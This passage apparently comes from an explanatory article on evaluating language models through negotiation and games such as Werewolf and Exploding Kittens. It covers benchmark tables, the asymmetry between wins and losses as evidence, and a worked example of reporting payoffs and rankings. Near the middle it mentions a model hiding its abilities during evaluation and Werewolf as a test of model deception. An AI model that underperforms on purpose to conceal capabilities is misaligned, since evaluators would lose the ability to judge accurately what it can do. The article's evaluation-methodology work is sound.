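| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Program that concedes 30% of its remaining margin per offer | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

GLM-5.1 got the best terms, but Opus 4.6 closed more deals, and their overall results were within the margin of error of each other. Doubao almost always reached a deal but on much worse terms. The simple program earned twice as much as GPT-4o mini, so a language model does not always beat a fixed rule.

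Because Zhang and colleagues know the program's hidden limit, urgency and stance, they can also investigate why a model falls short. They computed a near-optimal strategy against the program, then told the models these three values. GPT-4o mini still had 98% of its original gap to that strategy, so a lack of information was not its main problem. Claude Opus 4.7 closed the gap completely, which suggests that it can use the information but struggles to decide without it. In a match between two language models, either weakness would appear only as a low payoff.

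The design that provides this clarity also makes the negotiations less realistic. The formulas depend on prices, time and the pattern of the model's concessions, but not on the quality of its arguments, so a model gains nothing from being persuasive. The negotiations also concern only a price, so the model can't trade one issue for another. The strategy is near-optimal only against this program.

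Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with price ranges from real Amazon products, and the ranking of 11 models changed little (rank correlation 0.90). This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on invented prices. But the program followed the same rules in both versions, so the result can't show whether the ranking would hold against people or other language models.

### Why wins and losses count differently

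If a model repeatedly beats competent opponents, it must have whatever ability those wins required, at least with that prompt and software. A loss is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have it and fail to use it because of its prompt, its goal or its habits.

In Exploding Kittens, for example, one of the strongest moves is to answer an attack with another attack, which passes to the opponent all the turns a player owes and adds two more. The trained programs did this with 32% of their attacks, Gemma with 4% and Qwen with 0.6%, although the language models' prompt explained the rule. Qwen's losses show that it rarely used the rule, not that it couldn't, and a worked example in the prompt might have been enough to change its play.

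The difference matters most when evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues propose Werewolf as a safe way to test how well models deceive others and detect deception. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role, which they interpret as a sign of "systemic weaknesses" in deduction and deceptive persuasion. That is a fair description of how it played, but the results don't show that it would be unable to deceive people with a different prompt, or after the kind of training that transformed Qwen3-4B's bargaining.

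A pass can be much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks it. Suppose a model with a certain ability passes a test for it 60% of the time, and a model without the ability passes 1% of the time by luck. If the evaluator initially gives the model a 50% chance of having the ability, a pass raises that probability to 98%, while a failure lowers it only to 29%.

Five independent failures would lower it to about 1%. But five failures with the same prompt may all have the same cause, and would then provide little more evidence than one. An evaluator who argues that a model lacks an ability therefore needs to have tried to bring it out in varied ways, including different prompts, better software and further training. Even these attempts are less informative if the model has a reason to hide what it can do.

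A win may also show only that a player can beat a particular opponent. The Go program that beat KataGo lost to novices, so its wins over KataGo weren't evidence that it was good at Go in general.

### An example report

Ananda Kumar recommends publishing at least a rating, a record of opponents beaten and results against outside opponents, and stating which of these any headline claim relies on. A report on negotiation should also include payoffs, calculated for all negotiations and for completed deals alone.

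Suppose an evaluator tests three language-model agents, A, B and C, which outside benchmarks rank in that order, and a program that always demands 70 of the 100 points available. If two agents don't reach a deal, both get nothing. The prompt tells the language models to maximise their own points. Each pair negotiates 400 times and swaps seats halfway. In each pairing below, the first figure is the row agent's average payoff over all negotiations, and the second is its average over completed deals.

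| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the program | Average, all negotiations | Average, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 44 / 55 | 36 / 45 | 24 / 30 | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| **B** | 36 / 45 | – | 48 / 60 | 12 / 30 | 32.0 | 48.0 |
| **C** | 44 / 55 | 32 / 40 | – | 3 / 30 | 26.3 | 46.5 |
| **Program** | 56 / 70 | 28 / 70 | 7 / 70 | – | 30.3 | 70.0 |

If the language models' payoffs in completed deals with each other have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages over all negotiations have standard errors of 0.6 to 0.8. Each part of the report then supports some claims and not others:

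| Part of the report | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Table of pairs | C gets more than A when they meet | C is more capable than A |
| Total payoff | A earns the most against this pool | A beats most of its opponents |
| Agreed-only payoff | B gets better terms than A in the deals it makes | B earns more than A overall |
| Worst opponent | A averages at least 24 against everyone tested | No opponent could hold A below 24 |
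| Pool | The averages describe results against these agents | The order would survive a change of opponents |
| Uncertainty | A's lead over B in total payoff is unlikely to be luck | A would still lead with a different prompt |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The narrowest of these leads is 44 to 36, nearly six standard errors, so this cycle is very unlikely to be due to luck. A still has clearly the highest total payoff.

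A's first place also depends on the program. Without it, B would lead with an average of 42 points, followed by A with 40 and C with 38, though B's 2-point lead would be small enough to be luck. A reader who saw only the original averages could not tell that the order depended on one opponent.

Like the hardliner in the earlier three-agent example, the program outscores every opponent but does not earn the most overall. An evaluator who reported payoffs only from games that ended in agreement would put it far ahead of everyone else.

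### When one ranking is defensible

Detailed results for each pair of models may not help someone who has to choose just one, since a large pool can have hundreds of pairs. A single ranking is a fair answer when the results have a consistent order and different scoring methods agree.

Werewolf on Kaggle's platform meets this standard. The full record contains no cycles, and Elo, Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and the platform's own equilibrium rating all put the eight models in the same order. Some models with adjacent ranks are still hard to separate. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled the games, GPT-5.2 could place anywhere from second to fourth under ranked pairs. A ranking that showed these ranges would be simple and accurate, as long as readers understood that it ranked the models only as Werewolf players.

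A single ranking can also be defensible when there are cycles, if the user knows which opponents to expect. In the example, a company whose suppliers all hold out for 70 points should choose A, which earns 24 from the program, over B, which earns 12. A company whose suppliers all use C should choose B, which earns 48 from C, over A, which earns 36. Each company can rank the agents by average payoff, weighted by how often it expects to meet each opponent. A public leaderboard serves many users with different opponents, so its organisers have to choose the weights and should publish them with the ranking.
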